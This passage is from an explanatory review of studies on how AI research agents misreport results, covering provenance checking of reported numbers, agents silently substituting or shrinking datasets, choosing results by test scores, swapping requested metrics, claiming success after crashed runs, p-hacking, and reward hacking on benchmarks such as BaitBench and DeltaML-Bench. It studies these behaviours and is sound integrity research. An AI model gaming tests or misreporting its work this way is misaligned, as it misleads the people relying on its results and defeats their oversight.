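*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Here *C* is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words in the entry's label, line and file path. The numerator is the number of words they share. The denominator lowers the score of long, general labels, which share words with almost any sentence. For example, if *C* has eight words, *E* has six and they share four, the two sets contain ten different words, and the score is 4 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.45.

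The decoy test is a calculation of how unusual the score is:

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

The program requires *p* to be at most 0.1. If no decoy scores as high as the reported number, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single decoy with an equal score raises *p* to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails.

In one paper, the agent wrote that the "half-chain entropy" of a quantum system rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in its files round to this value. The better match, 0.87487, is stored under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores 0.38 because most of the label's words appear in the agent's sentence. None of the decoys, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high. Because *p* is 0.09 and the score is well above 0.12, the program certifies the number.

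In another paper, the agent reported 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, a network that converts raw sensor data into a more compact form. This value occurs 24 times in its files, so a plain search would accept it. But the best match, a configuration setting for a training profile, scores only 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program does not certify the number. The annotators, who could not see the program's verdicts, labelled the first number "traceable" and this one "wrong source".

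### How well the checker works

The researchers compared several methods on 129 labelled results that they had not used for tuning. Of these, 94 were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable among those accepted | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value alone | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Provenance checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
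| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Searching for the value alone is a nearly useless test, because it accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one of the two labelled samples and 95% in the other.

Across 211 labelled results, the checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). The researchers set the thresholds before labelling began, so they could not have tuned them to fit the labels. On new papers drawn after all development had finished, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

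The checker leaves most numbers undecided. In the fresh papers it certified only an estimated 23% of all results. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable (57% in the fresh papers and 72% in the earlier sample), so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "false" would be wrong more often than right. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 18 cases an unrelated entry had scored higher than the correct one. In 13 the correct entry fell just short of the threshold, typically because the sentence listed several results, which added many extra words. In the other six, the decoys matched equally well.

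The word score and the decoy test catch different errors. With the word score alone, 95 of 103 accepted numbers were traceable, and adding the decoy test did not raise that proportion. But the decoy test cut the acceptance rate for deliberately altered numbers from 19% to 1.3%, so it is the main protection against an invented value that happens to appear near a plausible label.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the same passages and candidate entries as the annotators. It found nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were wrong-source numbers, the error that the study set out to find.

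Neither method tests whether the experiment itself was sound, so the leaky classifier's 76% would earn a certificate too.

### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 14,577 eligible numbers from 99 of the 135 papers. Most of the other 36 papers had result files too large to process. On average, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from only four papers and 113 numbers.

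The researchers attribute this gap to the agents' reporting, not to how easy their files are to read. They argue that the checker found about half of the hand-labelled traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But the sampling plan aimed for about 40% certified numbers in each paper, which makes those two figures more similar. The checker certified 63% of all Sol's numbers, so it must have found well over half of the traceable ones. Its average across agents was only a third or slightly more. Clearer labels in Sol's result files probably explain part of its lead.

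Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of its integrity items, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three items per paper about where numbers came from, so it may have checked little beyond the headline results. When the researchers read 14 of this agent's uncertified numbers, they found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others were not in any file. They treat their explanation for the gap as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of the agent's numbers to test it.

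### Would another judge agree?

To see how much the verdicts depend on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric. Claude passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and Astra passed one.

| Developer of the agent | Papers | Items failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Items failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
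|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

A judge from a competitor also found the fewest faults in the work of OpenAI's agents, which partly answers the worry that Astra came first because it graded its own papers. The failure rate Claude reported dropped by the most percentage points for Anthropic's agents, which could be a sign of favouritism. But the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, and the rate for OpenAI's agents was already 3.5%, so it could not drop by much.

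The doubled pass count should be treated with caution because Claude graded 26 of the 30 papers only once, and its verdicts vary between gradings. In Lee and colleagues' consistency test, Claude's four gradings agreed on the integrity verdict for only 69% of papers, compared with 87% for Astra. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers deliberately included up to two passing papers from each agent that had any. Nobody asked human experts to settle the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate. Still, the share of papers that fail depends on the judge, and the 84% in the previous section comes from one judge.

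### Do longer runs cause more failures?

Papers that passed the integrity check came from runs with a median length of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for papers that failed. This may be because a longer run offers more chances for a mistake, consistent with the earlier arithmetic on small errors, or because the slower agents are less reliable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this with a regression that estimates how the share of passed items changes with the logarithm of run time. When run time was the only explanatory variable, each doubling of it was associated with a drop of about 3.6 percentage points in the share passed. They then added a separate baseline for each agent and each task, to account for some agents being slower and some tasks being harder. The drop shrank to about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.59).

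Lee and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing papers in pairs. When different agents worked on the same problem, the one that ran longer tended to pass fewer integrity items. Among papers by the same agent, neither running time nor the number of recorded steps was clearly related to the pass rate.

The failures therefore seem to depend much more on the agent than on the length of the run. "Agent" here means the model together with its harness, because most models ran in their own developer's software and the effects of the two can't be separated in these data. Nobody varied the running time experimentally, and the estimate is compatible with a small effect, a loss of up to about two points per doubling of the running time.

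## How do agents misuse datasets and change the planned experiment?

A reported number can match the agent's logs and still mislead if the agent used different data from what the user supplied or ran a different experiment from the one planned. Finding these faults requires knowing what the agent should have done, so the researchers cited in this section mostly used tasks whose correct procedure or answer they already knew.

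### An artificial task for research agents

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, two open-source systems that carry out a whole machine-learning project, from the idea to the finished paper. Both ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Meng and colleagues' audit also covered AI Scientist-v2 and found that some of its scores came from the wrong run.

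The researchers invented a task because, on a well-known dataset, the systems might have remembered from their training data which methods do well. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red", to decide whether the label is "accept" or "reject". The system must build a model that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and what scores were possible. They built a separate test for each of four faults.

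### Picking easy datasets

Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty to test whether the systems favour easy benchmarks. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and told the system to choose four. The list also included a "best score so far" for each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets, so a system could work out which were easy.

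Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 779 of those (82%) it took the first four on the list. A random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs. When the researchers removed the best scores from the instructions, it did so almost as often, in 738 of 927 runs (80%). The system was following the order of the list and showed no sign of choosing datasets by difficulty.

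AI Scientist-v2 favoured easy datasets. Of its 1,000 research plans, 350 named datasets from the list, and 47% of their choices were in the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 20% for an even spread. When the system was not shown the best published scores, the figure was 18%, based on 308 plans. The scores therefore caused the preference, but it is less clear why. The system may have chosen these datasets because it would do well on them, or it may have treated a high published score as a sign of an established benchmark.

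A reader of the finished paper would see results on four datasets, probably with a justification for choosing them, since the task asked for one. The reader would not be able to tell that the agent chose the datasets by list order and justified the choice afterward.

### Peeking at the test set, or replacing it

The test for data leakage relied on deliberately wrong labels. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets, and in half of the runs they flipped labels in the training set too. A model that has learned the hidden rule perfectly disagrees with every flipped label, so its highest possible score is

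ceiling = 1 − share of flipped labels

or 80% when a fifth of the labels are wrong. A score far above the ceiling means either that the model has learned the flipped test labels themselves, which requires access to the test set, or that the system evaluated it on other data.

The researchers ran each system 20 times and found that both sometimes replaced the data. They found no case of training on the test set.

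| System | Runs with a subset or self-made data | Test accuracy in those runs (ceiling in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 2 of 20 | 71.0% (70%), 66.0% (70%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 20 | 80.3% (80%), 100% (80%), 100% (80%), 97.5% (70%), 100% (70%) |

The instructions included code for loading the full dataset, so the systems did not need a substitute. In one run, Agent Laboratory evaluated its model on only part of the data. In another, it generated its own dataset, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. It mentioned neither change in its papers. AI Scientist-v2 also sometimes left such changes out of its papers. The perfect scores probably arose because the data that the system generated itself contained none of the planted errors.

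A score of 100% would look like a breakthrough on a benchmark where the best known score is 80%. Scores that exceed the best known score by less would attract no attention, and they could be luck, because a model's score on a random subset of 500 examples typically varies by about two points in either direction.

The ceiling test, however, can only detect large leaks. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 models scored below 54%, barely better than chance, and a model that weak could gain several points from a leak without coming near the ceiling. The test also could not have exposed the self-made dataset, where the score was 66%; the researchers noticed that dataset by other means. Their negative result makes it unlikely that the systems trained directly on the test labels, but it is little evidence against subtler misuse, such as early stopping on the test set. Lee and colleagues found that newer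 agents sometimes use held-out data during development.

### Choosing a flattering metric

For the third test, Luo and colleagues needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but gave different results. They defined shape-weighted accuracy as

SWA = Σ *cᵢrᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is the number of different shapes in example *i*, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the model labels the example correctly and 0 if not. An example with four shapes therefore counts four times as much as an example with one. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with colours.

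They then flipped 30% of the test labels among examples with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. A simple model scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA. In other runs, they flipped labels among examples with all four colours, and the same model scored 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher figure.

Neither system did so consistently. When the instructions listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which SWA was the lower of the two metrics. When CWA came first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only SWA, which was higher, but three runs are too few to establish a preference.

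AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In two runs it reported only SWA, which was the lower score, and in the remaining 16 it reported neither and substituted measures such as training loss. A substitute would look like an ordinary metric and might be correctly computed, so only a reader who had the original instructions could tell that the system had ignored them. The result would also not be comparable with earlier scores on the requested metrics.

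### Choosing among results by their test scores

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use an internal scoring step, the reward function, to decide which to pursue or report. That step should depend on validation scores, but Luo and colleagues found that it also had access to test scores.

To measure how much the test scores influenced the reward function's choices, the researchers picked five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers recorded which candidate the reward function chose, then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on validation data had the worst test score, and ran the function again. If the function did not use test scores, its choices should have stayed about the same. Each column below covers 200 trials.

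| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

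AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst candidate until the scores were reversed, and then it did so in 98 of 200 trials. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, perhaps because it scores each candidate separately, while AI Scientist-v2 compares all five at once.

The experiment shows that test scores affect which candidate the system chooses, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates published results. The choice would matter less in a normal project, where the candidate with the best validation score often has a good test score too. Roth's average gain of 0.040 AUC from choosing among configurations by their test scores gives a rough idea of the size. A reader would see only one test score and would not know how many candidates the system had compared on the same test set.

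Luo and colleagues also tested how well a model could detect the four faults from a paper alone. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge them. Given only the paper and the task description, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, including the leaks, so accuracy on naturally occurring faults could differ.

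### The developers' replies

Shah presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. *Science*, in a passage that Library Learning Space (2026) reposted, reported that the systems' misconduct included "making up data" and p-hacking, or running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* added that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The paper supports the charge of made-up data, but Luo and colleagues attribute the seven altered datasets to feedback within the systems that seems to favour quick, high-scoring solutions, and do not trace them to disappointing results.

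Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV, which cites *Science*. He added that current systems come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, a researcher behind AI Scientist-v2, said his team was not advocating publishing the systems' outputs as they are.

Neither of them disputed the findings in these remarks. Their answer is reasonable advice for users, but oversight would have to include the code and logs to be of much use, because the judge could learn little from the papers. The advice also doesn't protect readers of a paper whose human author skipped those checks.

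Schmidgall has since co-led a study in which 936 agents wrote 936 papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. The agents still often missed errors in experimental code when evaluation relied only on a paper's text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*.

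### Leaving parts of the experiment out

An agent may also depart from a plan because it can't carry it out. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) documented this in older agents. It gave them 461 tasks from 51 machine-learning papers, each with a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. The most common faults it highlights are code that lacks essential components (39.7%) and misclassified design variables (16.1%), for example when an agent holds constant something that the experiment should vary.

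*EXP-Bench* gives these two percentages in its introduction without a denominator, so we can't treat them as shares of the 461 tasks. In the main scores, the best agent on implementation, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, met 35% of the code requirements on average. The best agent overall, which ran on o3-mini, got everything right with working code in 0.5% of cases, or about two experiments. Current agents write far better code, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. A missing component is still hard to spot without checking the code, because a write-up based on the plan would describe it as if it existed.

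### Changing an experiment to make it run

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when an experiment is too demanding for the hardware or a download fails. They had a Claude-based agent reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning experiments on a limited budget.

Some adjustments are harmless. If a graphics card runs out of memory, for example, the agent can process the same images in smaller batches and combine the results before each model update. Shrinking the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64 would also let the program run, but the model would learn from much less detail, which changes the planned experiment.

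To separate the two, the researchers wrote the plan for each experiment in a file they call a contract. It lists the datasets, baselines, essential parts of the method, expected results, and limits on time and hardware. An audit then compares the agent's work with the contract in three ways.

1. A numerical check asks whether the new method beats the baseline, as it did in the original paper, and whether its score is close to the original. In symbols, *m* − *b* must have the same sign as *m*\* − *b*\*, and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| must not exceed a set tolerance. Here *m* is the method's score, *b* is the baseline's, and the asterisks mark the original values.
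2. Claude reads the agent's report and decides whether it meets all, some or none of the criteria.
3. A program searches the code for the essential parts of the method.

A further program assigns the faults to categories by searching the audit results for phrases such as "oracle", "from scratch" or "time budget".

Of the 30 runs, 17 had at least one fault. A run can appear in several rows of the table. The last column is an inference from each example.

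| Fault | Runs | Example | What a reader would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | DDIM, a fast method for generating images: the agent ran 4 of 12 planned conditions, and never the slower method it was meant to beat | A claim about speed without a proper comparison |
| Unauthorised change to the training or setup | 6 | PEGASUS, a model for summarising text: the agent trained it from scratch for three epochs on 50,000 examples instead of loading the pretrained version | A poor score under the name PEGASUS |
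| Core method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | BERT, a language model: the agent tested it on tasks of its own choosing instead of the specified ones | A plausible score on a different task |
| Conclusion reversed by the small scale | 4 | ViT, an image classifier that depends on large-scale pretraining: without it, older networks won | Evidence that seems to refute the original paper |
| Results under unexpected names | 2 | GraphSAGE, a method for network data: the output file used "acc" in some places and "accuracy" in others | Nothing unusual |

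The reproduction of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, contained the clearest false claim. All nine runs on simulated robots crashed, but the agent still reported success at continuous control, where actions can take any value in a range. It based this claim on CartPole, a simple balancing task where the only actions are pushing left or right.

Not all of the 17 faulty runs involve deception or even a hidden change. In five, the only problems were missing results or file names, which leaves 12 of 30 (40%) with a fault in the method, the setup or the conclusion. Some of those 12 could be honest failures. In the run for Improved DDPM, an image generator, training became unstable, so the expected advantage did not appear. In other cases, the agent may have openly reported what it left out.

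The audit has weaknesses too. The published algorithm for the numerical check confirms only that the results file has an entry for each dataset and for the method, which is much less than the formulas require. Sorting by key phrases can also produce errors, since "from scratch" may describe what the plan called for. Yu and colleagues' example contract allows smaller batches and fewer epochs, so it is not always clear which reductions are permitted.

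The most striking fault that Yu and colleagues describe is also the least certain. They report that agents replace a learned component with a simple lookup that already contains the answer, so a reader would see normal scores for a model that had learned nothing. Their example is a system that retrieves documents and then generates an answer from them (RAG). In one place they write that the generator failed to compile and that the agent substituted exact-match lookups, which reproduced the expected scores. In their detailed notes, the generator did run, but it answered from memory when retrieval failed and got only 1.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval worked. These accounts are incompatible, and none of the other 29 case notes describes a lookup.

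### Conclusions from a reduced experiment

Reducing an experiment can invalidate its conclusion even if the agent discloses every change. Suppose the company from the support-message example wants to know whether a large neural network beats a simple classifier. To save time, the agent trains both on 500 messages instead of 8,000, and the simple classifier wins. The simple classifier may well be better at 500 messages, because large networks often need more data, but this result doesn't show which would be better when trained on all 8,000.

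The same thing happened with ViT and PEGASUS. PEGASUS ended up 55% below a rival model that it had beaten in the original paper, but the agent had skipped the pretraining that the original result depended on. The figures would mislead a reader who didn't know how important pretraining was, even if the report mentioned that the agent had skipped it.

Newer agents also draw conclusions too early. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation by their main agents, but their accompanying essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes other problems. The agents proposed research directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on low-quality or synthetic data. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend on exploration and how often to request automated reviews. Even if the agents reported all their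 tests honestly, the negative results could still be wrong because the tests were too weak.

### Silent errors in data processing

Errors in preparing data are harder to notice than a replaced dataset, because the agent uses the right files and does roughly the right thing with them. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) measures these errors with questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Every question has a known answer, so the researchers could count programs that ran without an error but returned a wrong result.

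To answer such a question, an agent must use codes for things like country, age group and unit to select the right rows. The researchers compared agents with and without metadata that explains these codes. In two further conditions, an agent whose program failed could try again, seeing the error message in one condition but not in the other. The table gives the number of wrong outcomes. The condition with error messages had 90 runs, and the others probably did too.

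| Condition | Wrong filter | Wrong shape of result | Wrong unit | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metadata | 39 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Metadata | 4 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Metadata, retry with error message | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Metadata, retry without error message | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Giving the agents metadata nearly eliminated the wrong filters, which suggests that they had been guessing codes they could not look up. The most common errors were then in the shape of the result and in units. For example, a program might report unemployment in thousands of people when the question asked for a percentage of the workforce. A reader would notice an absurd number but could easily miss a mix-up between two kinds of percentage. Even in the best condition, one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

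Retrying helped with crashes but did not always lead to a correct answer. All 20 programs that agents repaired using an error message ran the second time, and 14 gave exactly the right result. The other six no longer crashed but gave wrong results without an error. When agents tried again without seeing the error message, 13 of 15 new attempts ran and 10 were right. The success rates were close, at 70% with the message and 67% without it, so the message seems to have helped little more than simply trying again.

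The one-in-five rate is lower than in Yan and colleagues' audit of DS-STAR, which found silent errors in 38% of all tasks. The two studies used different tasks and agents, so the gap doesn't show that one agent is less prone to silent errors. But in both studies, the fact that a program ran to the end was weak evidence that its answer was correct.

Simple rules can catch some of these errors. In the geomagnetic index case, where a faulty merge made a table 260 times too large, the system in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* first tried the merge on 100 rows. A rule that flags any table growing more than fivefold stopped the merge, and another detected that the share of missing values in the matching column had jumped by 45 percentage points. The agent corrected the code on its next attempt. Neither rule would detect a wrong unit, which doesn't change the number of rows or missing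 values.

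## Do agents take shortcuts and report only their best runs?

An agent can mislead readers by training many versions of a model and reporting the best one without saying how many it tried. This can happen even if the agent uses the right data, follows the plan and copies the result correctly from the log. Tracing the reported numbers back to the logs reveals nothing wrong, because each number comes from a real run.

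### The best of 20 equal runs

Suppose the company's agent trains its new classifier 20 times with different random seeds. The versions are equally good and average 72% accuracy, the same as the old classifier, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 points above the mean. The agent reports only this best score, 73.9%, and compares it with the old classifier's 72%, although nothing has improved. If it retrained the best version with a new seed, the score would on average fall back to 72%.

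In general,

expected excess of the best run = *σ* × *cₙ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *cₙ* is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Most of the inflation therefore comes from the first few runs. With 20 runs, the chance that the best one beats the average by at least a full point is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or 97%.

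Choosing the best version is a normal part of machine learning, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it as if it were an independent measurement. A reader who knows the number of runs and the spread of their scores can correct for this, but cannot work out either from the best score alone.

In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), agents searched for better settings for a network that solves a physics equation. One configuration had an error of 0.00066 in the search, lower than in any of ten later retrainings. The researchers attribute this to selection, though the original run had a one-in-eleven chance of being the best by luck alone. The improvement was still mostly real, because the retrained versions averaged less than a hundredth of the baseline's error.

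There is little direct evidence on how often agents pick their best runs and hide that they did so. Luo and colleagues found that two older systems let test scores influence which experiment they pursued, and Meng and colleagues found a third that tended to report its most favourable score. But *Into the Unknown* found that papers failed only 5% of the items on selective reporting. That figure could be too low, since a discarded run may have left no trace.

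### Telling a gain from noise

Reporting only the best run is especially misleading when gains are small. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

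Detecting gains of this size takes many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)² runs, where *σ* is the standard deviation. That is about 16 runs per version if the true difference equals one standard deviation, and 64 if it is half that.

Some agents check how much their results vary by chance. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar speed contest and gave its agents an estimate of the random variation that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and those runs tended to rank near the top. This doesn't prove that measuring the variation improved the results, because better agents may simply have been more likely to measure it. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a run with the same seed changes the result slightly, because graphics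 cards are not fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two methods on a shared seed can reveal smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

People who compare agents face the same problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 transcripts of agents fixing software bugs. An agent's score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its runs they counted, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling the tested agents apart on its single task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The agents' gains on that task were large compared with the noise, but they shrank by two thirds on data from a later year, which repeated runs on the same data would not have revealed.

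### Searching until a pattern appears

An agent can also select results within one analysis, by testing many relationships and reporting the strongest. In the blog post *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a dataset of 100 made-up people and asking for interesting patterns. He had filled its five demographic and six behavioural variables with random noise, so any pattern in them was a coincidence. Claude Code reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (a correlation of −0.23, *p* = 0.019) and supplied a graph.

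A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship. A single test has a 1.9% chance of giving *p* ≤ 0.019 in pure noise. Claude had run about 25. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives such a result is

1 − (1 − 0.019)²⁵ = 0.38

or more than one in three. When Kucharski pointed out that it had compared a lot of things, Claude applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the *p*-value by the number of tests. The result was 25 × 0.019 = 0.475, and Claude concluded that nothing in the data was significant.

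Kucharski then opened a fresh session, which produced different findings with equal confidence. The strongest was that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (*p* = 0.0001). This result would still be significant after the same correction, since 25 × 0.0001 is only 0.0025. The first session claimed to have made all the group comparisons but named a much weaker result as the strongest, so one of the sessions may have miscalculated or skipped a comparison.

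The second session had also included checks of whether the link between two variables depended on a third, such as whether the link between screen time and walking depended on age. Eleven variables form 55 pairs, and each pair can be combined with any of the other nine variables, which gives 495 combinations. An agent can test many of these in minutes. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the agent ran can't judge the *p*-value of the one it reports.

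### BaitBench: shortcuts the agent could ignore

Luck produced the misleading results in these examples. Shortcuts produce them more reliably, because they raise the score without making the model better on new cases. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three artificial machine-learning tasks and measured how often agents used them.

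Each task has 50 numerical features and 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. The agent gets a training set and a public test set, and repeatedly edits its solution to improve its score on the public set. The researchers then score the solution on a hidden set with the shortcut removed.

| Task | Shortcut | Effect on new data | Runs judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a value for rows that come from known sources, such as users or devices | Look up the source's values in the training data | No help with new sources | 82.5% |
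| Predict a value when each test row has near-copies in the training data | Copy the value from the near-copies | No help with rows that have no copies | 72.5% |
| Predict labels that are really coin flips | Fit the solution to the public test labels | Accuracy returns to 50% | 16.3% |

The design of the first task makes a shortcut tempting. Of the variation in the target, 40% comes from the features, 40% from an offset specific to each source, and 20% from noise. An honest model, which uses only the features, can at best reach an error of √0.6, or 0.77, measured in standard deviations of the target. On the public test, averaging the source's four training values also captures the offset and lowers the error to √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.5. A new source has no training values to average, so a pure lookup can only predict the overall average, and its error of about 1 is worse than the honest model's.

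In the coin-flip task, the smallest version has only 20 test rows, so the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of 20 independent sets of guesses would average about 71% accuracy, compared with only 52% if there were 2,000 test rows. The smaller gain from picking the best set may partly explain why reward hacking across all tasks fell from 71% of runs at 100 rows to 48% at 100,000, although it did not fall in the task with known sources. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest solution easier to find.

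Each of seven agents was run 180 times, half with a standard prompt and half with an added rule. The rule prohibited relying on leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources or similar shortcuts, and required the agent to discard any suspect result and report the problem.

| Agent | Standard prompt | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
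| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the average by only six points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's rates are low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Asking agents to judge each experiment's validity as they logged it didn't help.

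Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, made these decisions and agreed on 94% of runs. A third model, from a developer with no agent in the test, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. The judges' instructions defined reward hacking broadly. A run counted if the agent exploited the shortcut deliberately, but also if ordinary optimisation produced a model that did well in public and badly on the hidden set. Many standard methods predict from similar training rows, so they would pick up near-copies automatically. In the coin-flip task, agents often used the test labels to compare models, which the task forbade, but the judges were told to count this only if it affected the submitted solution. The overall rate of 57% is therefore a better measure of how often the final model depended on a shortcut than of how often an agent knowingly broke a rule.

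These tasks also make cheating unusually easy. In preliminary tests on a more open-ended project, improving the training of a language model, Prasad and colleagues found no clear cheating, even when they put the agents under pressure.

### How integrity checks change the success rate

A benchmark that doesn't check for shortcuts counts them as successes. In *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), agents receive 48 published machine-learning projects and try to beat the reported result of each. One program searches the submitted code for signs of fabrication, such as hard-coded scores, and another checks that training left plausible logs and model files. Language models also examine the code and the full record of the run.

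The agents ran on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. In a standard harness, the checks flagged a large share of runs. The last column below adds the flagged runs to the successful ones, which gives the highest success rate the benchmark could have shown without the checks.

| Agent in the standard harness | Success rate | Flagged runs | Upper limit without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 24.5% | 33.3% | 57.8% |
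| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 22.9% | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 9.4% | 10.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6% | 9.4% | 25.0% |

The true effect of the checks is probably smaller, since some flagged runs would have failed anyway. Some flagged runs may also have been honest, because a missing model file is enough to invalidate a run. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often the checks were wrong. The checks also do not address selection of the best result. Any improvement over the published number counts as a success, so an agent that tries enough equally good versions can succeed by luck.

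The checks flagged no runs in a second harness, which the researchers built themselves. This harness explores several solutions in parallel. The researchers did not test which feature was responsible for the result, and they warn against concluding that the harness prevents gaming.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) measured cheating on hacking tasks rather than machine learning. The average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when the researchers removed passes obtained by cheating, which made up more than a third of all passes.

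### CheatBench: newer agents on other kinds of work

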